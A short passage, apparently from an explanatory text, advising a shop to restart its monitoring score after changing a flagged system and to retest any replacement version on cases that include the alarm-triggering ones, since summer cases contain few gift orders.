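Whichever response the shop chooses, it should start a new score afterwards, because the old one is based on a version or a set of permissions no longer in use. A replacement version has to pass the usual approval test, on cases that include the ones that set off the alarm. Reusing only the summer's cases would test it on few gift orders, since they make up just 4% of those cases.
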